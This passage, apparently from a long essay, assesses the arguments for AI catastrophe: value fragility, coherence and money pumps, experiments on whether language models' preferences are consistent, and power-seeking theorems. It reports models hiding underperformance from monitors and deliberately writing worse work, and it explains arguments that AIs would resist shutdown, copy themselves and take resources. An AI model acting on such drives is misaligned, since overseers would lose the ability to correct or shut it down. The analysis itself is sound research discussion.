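Training has also succeeded in ways that a pessimist about goals might not have expected. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, started with GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text and often ignored what users asked for. They had people write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then used the rankings to train it further. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The trained models also tended to follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although such examples were rare in the extra training. This would not have happened if training had taught only a list of approved answers. A theory of trained goals has to account for both this result and Bensinger's example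 of good behaviour that breaks down in Portuguese.

The experiments on bad goals contain similar evidence. Betley and colleagues' model stayed normal when the insecure code had an innocent purpose, so whether the training pushed it toward bad goals depended on the content. In OpenAI's follow-up, a few hundred good examples undid much of the damage. Heylighen points out that newer language models resolve difficult moral dilemmas better as their reasoning improves. This is weaker evidence about the models' goals, because the strong version is compatible with an AI understanding morality. But it is evidence against the older worry that human concepts would be too hard to get into a machine.

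Yudkowsky and Soares think that serving users well or scoring well on ethics tests is little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. A model with other goals might behave just as well while it was weak, and a model with roughly decent goals might change once it had options that no one had tested. Both are possible, and GPT-6 Astra shows that ordinary monitoring can fail to detect that a model is holding something back. But if good behaviour is almost no evidence, the strong version's confidence needs another justification, and neither the evolution analogy nor the counting argument can provide it. The experiments so far suggest that training usually produces something close to the intended behaviour but sometimes produces serious, hidden departures from it. Researchers could find and partly correct the causes of several of these departures, and none of the departures involved a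 model whose settled aim was a world without people.

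## Why a small error in values might lose almost everything

If training usually produces something close to the intended behaviour, advocates of the strong claim must explain why close is not good enough. For many years their explanation was the fragility of value. The modest version of this idea, that human values are hard to write down, is one hardly anyone disputes. The strong version is that an AI with 90% of those values right would still produce a future worth almost nothing.

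### Complexity and fragility

The two versions concern different properties, complexity and fragility. Values are complex if stating them takes a long description, and fragile if leaving out one part of that description ruins the result. Neither property implies the other. A digital photograph of a face takes millions of numbers to describe, but people can still recognise the face after a tenth of the pixels have turned grey. A telephone number has only ten digits, but a caller can't reach the right person if one is missing.

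Yudkowsky illustrated the complexity of human values in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Someone whose mother is inside a burning building wishes for her to be further from the building's centre. An explosion that throws her out would grant the wish. The wisher could add that she must be alive, but she might still be horribly burned. Yudkowsky argued that the full list of what the wisher wants is finite but long, and that it cannot be reduced to one thing such as happiness.

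Arbital's *Complexity of value* explains why this might matter more for values than for facts. An AI that learns to answer many different factual questions has probably picked up a general method, such as preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, and that method will work on new questions too. According to the complexity thesis, values have many independent parts rather than a simple core, so an AI that has learned to act well in three kinds of situation may lack the part it needs in a fourth. This is a reason to expect gaps in an AI's values, but it doesn't show how much value would be lost because of a gap.

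### Yudkowsky's argument for fragility

Yudkowsky's answer was that some gaps would cost nearly everything. In *Value is Fragile*, an essay of 2009 that the website Read the Sequences carries, he claimed that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless a goal system that has inherited human morality in detail shapes it. He described three minds that each have nearly all human values and lack one part:

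- The first has no sense of boredom. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.
- The second wants the feelings that people enjoy most but does not care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, and has done neither.
- The third values everything that humans value except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether such a mind was possible.

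Yudkowsky argued that most possible goal-directed agents would explore only as long as exploring helped them achieve their goals, and would then repeat the best thing they had found without getting bored. He thought that wanting novelty for its own sake was a quirk of human evolution. He denied that he was being narrow-minded, saying he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he could not begin to understand. But he thought that only an agent with something like human values would work towards such a galaxy, and that without those values the likely result was a universe full of paperclips.

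The essay states a conclusion more than it argues for one. Yudkowsky wrote that it relied on about 75% of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and he asked readers to take those as given. His thesis is also more cautious than its reputation suggests. He wrote that there is more than one part of our values whose loss alone would destroy all value, but that this isn't true of every part.

The strength of this argument depends on how many such parts there are. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of getting each part right, independently of the others. If three parts are indispensable, it has a 73% chance of getting them all right. With ten, the chance falls to 35%, and with fifty to about half a percent. Only the last figure would support near certainty of disaster, and Yudkowsky didn't say how many parts are indispensable.

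He compared nearly right values to a nearly right telephone number in his conference paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), and Issawiki's *One wrong number problem* quotes the passage. MIRI repeated the comparison in 2013 and added that Friendly AI is more like a threshold to cross than a score to raise by 10% at a time.

The telephone number analogy explains what it would mean for values to be fragile, but it isn't evidence that they are. Dialing one wrong digit means not reaching the intended person at all, whereas leaving the vanilla out of a cake makes it only slightly worse. The dispute is over whether a small error in human values would lose almost everything, as with the number, or only a little, as with the cake.

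The boredom example is better because it is about a value. But if the aliens in the 2013 version share almost all human values, they presumably also love particular friends, want to understand the world and care about their children, which would draw them away from the replay. Yudkowsky's result requires them to give up nearly everything else they value for a little more of the peak experience. The reader also has to agree that the millionth repetition is worth almost nothing. Many people would, but someone who thinks that pleasure simply adds up would call this future wonderful.

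### When an omission is ruinous

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model with counterparts to both assumptions. In the model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The human gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues it indefinitely.

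Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could score higher by reducing it a little and using the freed resources for something in its objective, so it would not have settled yet.

That need not be a disaster, since the human may not mind much. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the result is arbitrarily bad, whichever attributes the human leaves out. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or terrible. This tends to hold when each extra unit of a good matters less than the one before, or takes more resources to get. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall a very long way before it reaches its minimum.

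In this example, two goods, *a* and *b*, share 10 units of some resource, and the AI knows only about *a*. The last three columns show three possible versions of what humans really value.

| *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* | √*a* + √*b* | ln *a* + ln *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 10 | 3.19 | −4.61 |
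| approaching 10 | approaching 0 | 10 | approaching 3.16 | towards −∞ |

If true value is *a* + *b*, each good is a perfect replacement for the other, so leaving out *b* loses nothing. With square roots, humans would prefer a mixture, but plenty of *a* partly makes up for having no *b*, and they get about 71% of the best possible value. In the last column, no amount of *a* can make up for the loss of *b*, because the natural logarithm, ln, falls without limit as its input approaches zero. Maximising *a* therefore drives true value towards minus infinity.

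The outcome also depends on how hard the AI optimises. If it starts with 2 units of *a*, its work benefits humans until *a* reaches 5. An AI that stopped at 8 would leave them as well off as at the start, even in the logarithmic case. The ruin comes from the last few steps, which a maximiser takes because they still raise its score slightly. A guaranteed minimum of 1 unit of *b* would also prevent the ruin, because true value could then fall no lower than 2.20.

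The paper's own example also ends in a partial loss. The designers of a website that ranks content care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, but the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, so each gets harder to increase as it grows. The best ranking has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, it ends with about 7 of each and nothing of the other two, for a total of about 14. The community is much worse off, but most of the value remains.

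Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered two ways to avoid this loss. In the first, the robot leaves every attribute missing from its objective unchanged, so any gain by its own measure is a real gain. However, it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. In the second, people keep updating the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and lets them change its objective. Advocates of the strong claim expect a superintelligence to violate the last two conditions, for reasons unrelated to the fragility of value.

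Real human values probably fall into more than one column. Paintings can partly replace music, for example, but nothing can replace breathable air. This fits Yudkowsky's cautious wording, in which some omissions are fatal and others are not, but it does not support the idea that nearly any 10% error would be fatal.

### Values that have already changed

Goertzel doubted that human value was particularly fragile and called it fairly robust. In the text carried by the IEET, he argued that it has "evolved and morphed over time", already takes many forms, and will probably keep changing together with AGI. He also thought it too fuzzy and shifting to specify formally. People mostly grasp values through experience and empathy, so he expected an AGI to learn them best by interacting with people.

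History counts against comparing values to a telephone number, where one wrong digit reaches the wrong person. A Roman senator and a modern Norwegian disagree about slavery, religion and the position of women. Each might find parts of the other's ideal society appalling, but neither would find it as empty as a universe of paperclips. Joe Carlsmith points out that the argument that value is fragile, if it works at all, could easily apply between two humans with slightly different values. Someone who fully accepts the argument should therefore expect a future optimised for their neighbour's values to be nearly worthless. Some people will accept that conclusion, but it makes the thesis look less obvious.

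Yudkowsky has a good reply on one point. The people who changed human values judged each change with human brains, using standards they mostly shared, and none of them could push a single value to its limit. The historical record therefore covers only the upper rows of the table. It is good evidence that values can survive a lot of change when nobody optimises very hard, but weak evidence about a superintelligence that optimises hard.

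### Do language models already have the list?

Goertzel also suggested that machines should pick up values from people instead of from a formal definition, which is close to what developers later did. Language models learned about values from human writing and then from human feedback. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that the models' success should make MIRI more optimistic.

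Barnett distinguished between an AI that understands human values, one that can reliably tell people which outcomes are good, and one that cares about those values. He granted that MIRI had never doubted that a superintelligence would understand them. But MIRI had treated building the second kind of AI as a serious problem of its own, which it called "value identification". Barnett thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was close to solving this problem about as well as an ordinary person would. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it usually did what users meant even when their words allowed something else.

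He had evidence that MIRI expected more trouble. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and explained that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that were so, an AI able to discuss ethics would arrive too late to help with alignment. Bensinger later conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to be so good at language so early.

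MIRI replied that knowing values is different from caring about them. Yudkowsky added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* denying that the piece claims superintelligences would struggle to understand or predict human values. He wrote that the complexity that matters is in what developers have to make the AI *want*. Soares had likewise said that most of the problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all.

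The distinction is sound. A con artist may understand his victim's wishes perfectly, and GPT-6 Astra held back on safety research that it knew its developers wanted done. But Barnett had already accepted that GPT-4 might not care about human values. He argued that the complexity of those values now adds much less to the difficulty. Developers who can ask a model whether an outcome is good no longer have to write out everything that makes it good. Getting an AI to act on the answers is still hard, but complexity is no longer the main reason. He concluded that the complexity of value rules out only very naive approaches, such as writing the values by hand, which seems right and removes most of what the modest version once added to the case for doom.

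This is a weaker objection to fragility than to complexity. GPT-4's judgements mostly concern the kinds of situation that people write about. A superintelligence searching for the outcome that a model would rate highest might find one that nobody has described, where the rating is badly wrong. In the table, *a* is a good guide to true value between 2 and 5 but a terrible one near 10. Barnett replied that it was unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and that the demand went beyond Yudkowsky's own essay on wishes, in which everything the wisher wants is already in the wisher's brain. That is a fair reading of the essay. But it might also be dangerous for an extremely powerful optimiser to search for whatever an ordinary person would rate highest, and experience with chatbots can't rule that out.

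### Why the advocates moved on

By then the advocates were relying on fragility much less. In a 2022 essay on why he expected AGI to be ruinous, Yudkowsky wrote that he was no longer talking about getting an AI to hold exact human values. He would settle for a useful AGI that did not kill literally everyone, and he thought that current techniques would not achieve even that. An AI that kept eight billion people alive in a dull and repetitive future would meet this much lower standard, but not the one from 2009.

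Yudkowsky made the change explicit in a 2025 comment that Bensinger quoted. He wrote that his book with Soares does not press the old fragility thesis, because current methods are too crude to produce a near miss, such as an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not about music or freedom. He expected something worse, in which a few of the AI's goals roughly match human values during training, but what best satisfies those goals in new conditions is nothing like what the developers hoped for.

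The strong claim can survive this change. As Carlsmith noted, fragility is mainly about how good the future would be once a superintelligence controls it, and the basic argument that an AI would take control if it easily could does not depend on fragility. Its advocates also no longer have to defend the doubtful idea that a future with 90% of human values is worth almost nothing.

But they then have to show that the errors will be large. The evidence from training does not yet support this, since today's models mostly behave roughly as intended, with some serious exceptions. Discussing the book, the philosopher William MacAskill similarly argued that current AIs are imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically misaligned. If more powerful AIs are like that too, the errors that matter are small ones, and the strong claim depends after all on small errors in values losing almost everything.

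Bensinger's answer to MacAskill restores part of this argument. He argued that AIs will keep finding new options as they become more capable, and that attempts to make their goals robust will inevitably leave them brittle in some respect that matters. This version doesn't depend on a value being left off a list, but it still assumes that one weak spot is enough to lose almost everything. Barnett and two colleagues complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the case for doom is hard to test, and their complaint has some force here, because a model's good behaviour in familiar conditions cannot count against a prediction about conditions that no model has yet faced.

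Carlsmith has suggested a more realistic test case than paperclips: an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of all three. In ordinary use it would behave much like an AI with the right ideas, but it might behave differently if it had enough power and few limits on the options it considered. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how extreme the optimisation would have to be before the difference became disastrous.

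## From having goals to maximising them consistently

How much harm an AI with slightly odd values would do depends partly on how hard it pursues them. Most people pursue their goals with breaks and compromises, and stop when they have done enough. The modest version of this commitment is that useful AI systems will pursue goals. Hardly anyone disputes this, since companies want AI agents that keep working until they finish a task. The strong version is that as AIs become more capable, they will come closer to being consistent maximisers, whose choices all serve one stable ranking of outcomes, and that they will leave nothing for anything else.

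The main theoretical case for the strong version is the coherence argument. According to this argument, an agent whose choices are inconsistent will needlessly lose things it values, so a sufficiently capable agent will remove its inconsistencies until it behaves like a maximiser.

### The money pump and the expected-utility theorem

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap something for what it likes better. It starts with A and $100, and a trader offers it three swaps:

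| Swap | The agent gives | The agent gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | C | $99 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | $98 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | $97 |

The agent welcomed every swap, but it now holds what it started with and has three dollars less. After 33 rounds it will have one dollar left. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent with a consistent ranking cannot be exploited this way, because no consistent ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

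A ranking alone does not settle choices that involve risk, such as whether to give up a certain good for a chance of something better. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern dealt with these in a theorem of the 1940s. It concerns agents whose preferences meet four conditions, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). In terms of drinks, they are roughly these:

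- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** An agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water.
- **Independence.** An agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a 30% chance of tea to a 30% chance of coffee, if it gets water otherwise in both cases.
- **Continuity.** For the same agent, some gamble between tea and water is better than coffee for certain, and some other gamble between them is worse.

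Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose tea has a utility of 1 and water has a utility of 0. If the agent finds coffee exactly as good as a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water, coffee has a utility of 0.7. The agent will refuse to swap its coffee for a 50% chance of tea and a 50% chance of water, because that gamble has an expected utility of only 0.5.

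Omohundro used this mathematics to predict how machines would behave. His 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives" argued that AIs with goals would want to be rational, would therefore express their goals as a utility function, and would then protect that function from change. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in a 2021 online discussion with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. He said that an agent will have money pumped out of it unless it gives possible futures some quantitative weight. As homework, he suggested working out, a few dozen times, how to extract money from agents whose choices seem to break the rules of expected utility. On this view, humans should not expect to find such a flaw in a superintelligence, because it would already have found and repaired the flaw.

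### What the agent cares about

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches at random maximises a function that gives one point, at each moment, to the movement it actually makes and none to any other. Nobody can lead this robot through a series of trades that is sure to lose it money, yet it isn't pursuing any goal. So saying that a superintelligence will maximise some utility function does not, by itself, rule out anything it might do. One reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the objection as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

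The money pump argument also depends on how we describe what the agent values. An essay from AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a round trip to Paris. The traveller pays to go there and back and ends up at home with less money, but nobody has cheated them, because they wanted the trip. An agent that swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A might likewise value the swaps themselves. The money pump shows a mistake only if the agent cares about what it is left with, rather than the swaps.

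Katja Grace disagreed with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), arguing that coherence arguments still give a reason to expect AIs to become more goal-directed. Training is one plausible cause. Developers often score an AI on results, such as whether a program it writes passes a set of tests. A strategy that goes round in circles wastes effort and scores badly, so training tends to remove it. This is a better argument than the theorem alone, but it depends on facts about how people train AIs. It also supports consistency mainly on the kinds of task that developers score, so an AI could pursue passing tests relentlessly and have no settled preferences about most other things.

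A consistent agent need not be insatiable either. An agent that gives a utility of 1 to every future with at least ten paperclips, and 0 to all others, meets all four conditions. It might make some effort to secure its ten paperclips, but it has no use for an eleventh. The advocates need a further claim, about what the ranking contains or what the agent would do to protect it, to show that an AI with a consistent ranking would use up all available resources.

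### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects that an agent can avoid exploitation without being a maximiser. He examined the theorems cited for the coherence argument and found that none proves what people say it does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about exploitation. Other results are, but they either concern only beliefs or assume that preferences are complete. He traced the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities and overlooked completeness.

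An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it always has to choose something. Thornley pointed out that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make them prefer it. If the extra dollar makes no difference, they have what he calls a preferential gap, and no single set of utilities can represent their preferences.

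There is a money pump for such people too. The owner of the egg might swap it for the album, since they don't prefer the egg. They might then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since they don't prefer the album to that either. They are now a dollar worse off. Thornley's solution is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. Having given up the egg, the owner refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. He showed that this rule protects an agent from every money pump of this kind and never makes it act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can think ahead.

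Some readers thought the rule was an ad hoc fix, and that a capable AI would more likely end up with complete preferences because they are simpler. That may be true, but it is a guess about what training produces, and no theorem supports it. Thornley's objection is also of limited reassurance, because an AI might have no preference between two factory designs and still prefer either of them to human survival.

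### Whether hard problems require a maximiser

In his 2015 essay, Goertzel made the broader objection that Bostrom and Yudkowsky pictured every intelligent system as a reward-maximiser, and so treated the dangers of one way of building AI as dangers of AI in general. He preferred the "open-ended intelligence" of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, researchers at the Global Brain Institute. In their account, an intelligent system organises itself and outgrows its earlier form while its environment does the same, and maximising a reward isn't central to this process.

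Open-ended intelligence is more an outlook than a design, and the AI industry took the opposite approach; companies now train their leading models partly by reinforcement learning. But training a system on rewards does not make it a reward-maximiser. The network that ran past the coin had learned a habit that used to earn rewards, and kept to it when the rewards stopped.

Yudkowsky answers doubts like Goertzel's by arguing from what it takes to solve hard problems. Only a few of the vast number of possible actions lead to a cure for a disease, so an AI that reliably finds them must be choosing actions by their outcomes, whatever its designers intended. In the discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky described this as "navigating a path through time" and said that a mind can do it without thinking explicitly about consequences.

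Ngo asked about an agent that turns down money out of honour. Yudkowsky answered that either honour helps the agent achieve some final outcome, or pressure to achieve such outcomes would not have produced it. Ngo replied that people don't experience their instinct against killing as a means to anything, although evolution produced it. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that people have poor insight into their own minds. He also argued that although the brain is large, the pattern that makes its behaviour coherent is simple, and that simple patterns carry over to new situations.

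More generally, Ngo worried that powerful abstractions become messier when applied to the real world. Yudkowsky's early writings had concentrated on AIs that improve themselves, and he admitted he had not foreseen how far developers could get with sheer computing power. Ngo argued that something equally unforeseen might make the theory of goal pursuit less relevant, and that the argument for extinction must assume this won't happen. Yudkowsky replied that he had always allowed for a "miracle". He put the chance that one would save humanity at under 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to make use of it.

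Yudkowsky is right that an AI has to steer toward outcomes to solve hard problems. But the strong version of the argument also requires a single ranking of all outcomes that carries over from one task to the next. A navigation program doesn't need one, since it stops once it has found the fastest route. Curing a disease takes far more planning in a far less predictable world, so the comparison may not hold for such work. Soares, who joined the discussion, thought much of the disagreement was about whether AIs that think in less dangerous ways could do enough to end the danger, or would at least exist long enough for researchers to learn from them.

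### How consistent are the models' choices?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested in *Utility Engineering* whether language models have consistent preferences. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then took random sets of three outcomes and checked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets. The largest models did so in less than 1%.

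Larger models also fit expected utility theory better, in that the value they placed on a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest just over 60% of the time.

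This is evidence for part of the strong version, because nobody set out to give the models a consistent ranking, yet their rankings became more consistent as the models grew. But most of the choices were hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. When the models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones again had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Part of this trend came from weak models that tended to choose an option by its position. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for professional tasks, and the weaker correlation could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues preferred the full figures, since a model that chooses by position is incoherent whatever the reason.

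Random error alone does not explain the remaining cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models which of two people a runaway car should hit. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found that random error around a single ranking could not account for such patterns, and that in many cases a mixture of several rankings predicted the choices better.

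A mixture of rankings can produce cycles even if each ranking is consistent. Suppose a model follows each of these rankings a third of the time: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A money pump exploits this kind of cycle. But the tested models were fairly small, and one ranking was enough to describe the choices of some of them, including Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas.

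Consistency also varies with the question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models express a person's preferences as numbers, in examples about flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. However, the models were judging someone else's wishes, so the results are weaker evidence of what the models themselves would pursue.

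The result hardest to reconcile with the strong version comes from Zhou and Ackerman (2026), *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first confirmed that seven models had stable rankings of outcomes, which predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. If the models consistently acted on their rankings, they should have worked harder for outcomes near the top. But judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

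The models were able to do better work, because judges preferred their entries 77% of the time when the instructions stressed the importance of doing well. So a model can rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman did find one kind of prize that made a difference. The models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something plainly harmful, much as GPT-6 Astra held back on safety research. Some of the models' values therefore affect their behaviour, but in this experiment the models showed no sign of a general drive to get what they prefer.

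### Systematic and random errors

A consistent maximiser with the wrong goal would fail in the same direction every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail like that. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts. If a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, the error is systematic, which statisticians call bias. If its answers are scattered, the error is random, or variance. Their measure of incoherence is the random share of the total:

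incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors became. The extra time that hard questions take doesn't fully explain this, because long attempts at a question were much more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, although about equally accurate.

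Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally or less coherent, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, systematic error fell faster than random error, so the networks' grasp of the goal improved faster than their consistency in pursuing it.

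Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. They also argued that maximisers are a tiny fraction of possible systems, so developers are unlikely to get one without considerable effort. This is another counting argument, with the same weakness as the one about schemers. Developers also do put considerable effort into making AIs that achieve objectives.

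Incoherence is also easy to misread because it measures the share of a model's error that is random. Suppose a model's total error falls from 0.40, half of it random, to 0.10, of which 80% is random. Its incoherence has risen from 50% to 80%, but its random error has fallen from 0.20 to 0.08, so it behaves more consistently. Developers can reduce random error further. In the experiments, averaging many answers to the same question reduced it, and giving models a larger reasoning budget helped slightly in most cases. Averaging is harder when an AI acts in the world, because it often cannot undo a step and try again.

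The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believed that training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worried about cases where training rewards the wrong thing. As a model becomes more capable, its random errors should shrink and its behaviour should move closer to what its training rewarded. In those cases, most of the remaining error will be systematic, and the model will pursue the wrong objective more and more reliably.

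## From almost any goal to seeking power

An AI that reliably pursued a wrong objective might still be harmless if it had no reason to interfere with people. Advocates of the strong claim therefore have to explain why an AI with almost any wrong goal would take control of the world. They appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means are useful for most goals. The modest version is that some AIs will try to stay in operation and gain resources because doing so helps with many goals. The strong version is that nearly every capable AI with the wrong goals will seek enough power to disempower humanity, which means permanently taking away people's control over their own future.

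### Omohundro's robot and Bostrom's list

Omohundro's 2008 paper opens with the example of a chess-playing robot, in a passage Clark (2026) quotes in *The Veto Variable*. Omohundro warned that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because it can't win games while it is off and more computers would help it find better moves. Omohundro described such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

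Bostrom's 2012 paper lists five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology, and resources. Keeping one's goals is the least obvious. If someone changes a paperclip maximiser's goal to minimising paperclips, the world will probably end up with fewer of them, so the machine's present goal gives it reason to resist the change. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applied the list to an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of π. It would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats. Humans might be threats, and they are made of matter it could use.

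Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Having power would help an agent achieve most goals.
2. Most intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. Most intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control.

For example, Thorstad finds money useful for many of his goals and works for a salary, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Like most people, he finds the prospect of ruling the world unappealing. The strong version needs all three claims, while the modest version needs only the claim about usefulness and a weak form of the claim about pursuit.

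### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the thesis its best-known mathematical form. They studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the most reward possible.

Suppose the agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads only to shutdown, while the right door lets the agent settle in any of three other end states. The agent cares about its average reward over a very long time, so only the end state matters. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest one, so the right door is optimal three times in four. With nine end states behind it, the right door would be optimal nine times in ten.

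The proof does not depend on random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Six of these put the highest reward on shutdown, and the other 18 put it behind the right door. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one set of end states contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. They applied this result to the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost is stuck in one "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

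They define the power of a state, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5. A state from which the agent can move straight to the best of three others has a power of 0.75. So in this case the door that is usually optimal also gives the agent more power.

### What the theorem leaves out

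The theorem is about optimal policies, which developers do not produce. Ngo objected to Turner that an optimal policy is more like a cheat sheet than a skill. Ngo knew almost nothing about the optimal way to play the video game StarCraft, but he could still say with confidence that AlphaStar, a program that plays it very well, would not take over the world. Turner disagreed at the time, but later wrote that Ngo had been right and that failing to listen had made his own work much less useful. He still thought the theorems were somewhat informative about agents that plan with an internal goal.

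Later proofs relaxed the assumption. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, considered ways of making decisions that range from optimal to random. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered agents that have learned some goal consistent with their training. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the right behaviour in the training situations. In a new situation, most of those functions would favour avoiding shutdown.

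Thorstad rejects that assumption in a companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, because they have learned about theft in general. Under Krakovna and Kramár's assumption, a model trained not to steal goats or garden snakes would be as likely as not to steal the albino one. Language models plainly generalise better than that. But the network that ran past the coin shows that a learned goal can also generalise badly, so counting can't settle the question here, just as it can't for scheming.

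The worked case also assumes that the AI loses nothing by seeking power. Suppose instead that people guard the right door, and that fighting them permanently lowers the reward behind it. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a loss of 0.25 cuts the right door's chance of being optimal from 75% to about 50%, and a loss of 0.5 cuts it to about 27%. A weak AI might therefore have good reason to accept shutdown, while one that could win with little loss would not.

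Finally, the theorem doesn't show how much power an agent would seek. An agent could avoid shutdown without interfering with anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they don't prove it, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power means disempowering others. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so rewards in practice are not arbitrary.

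### Is power worth pursuing?

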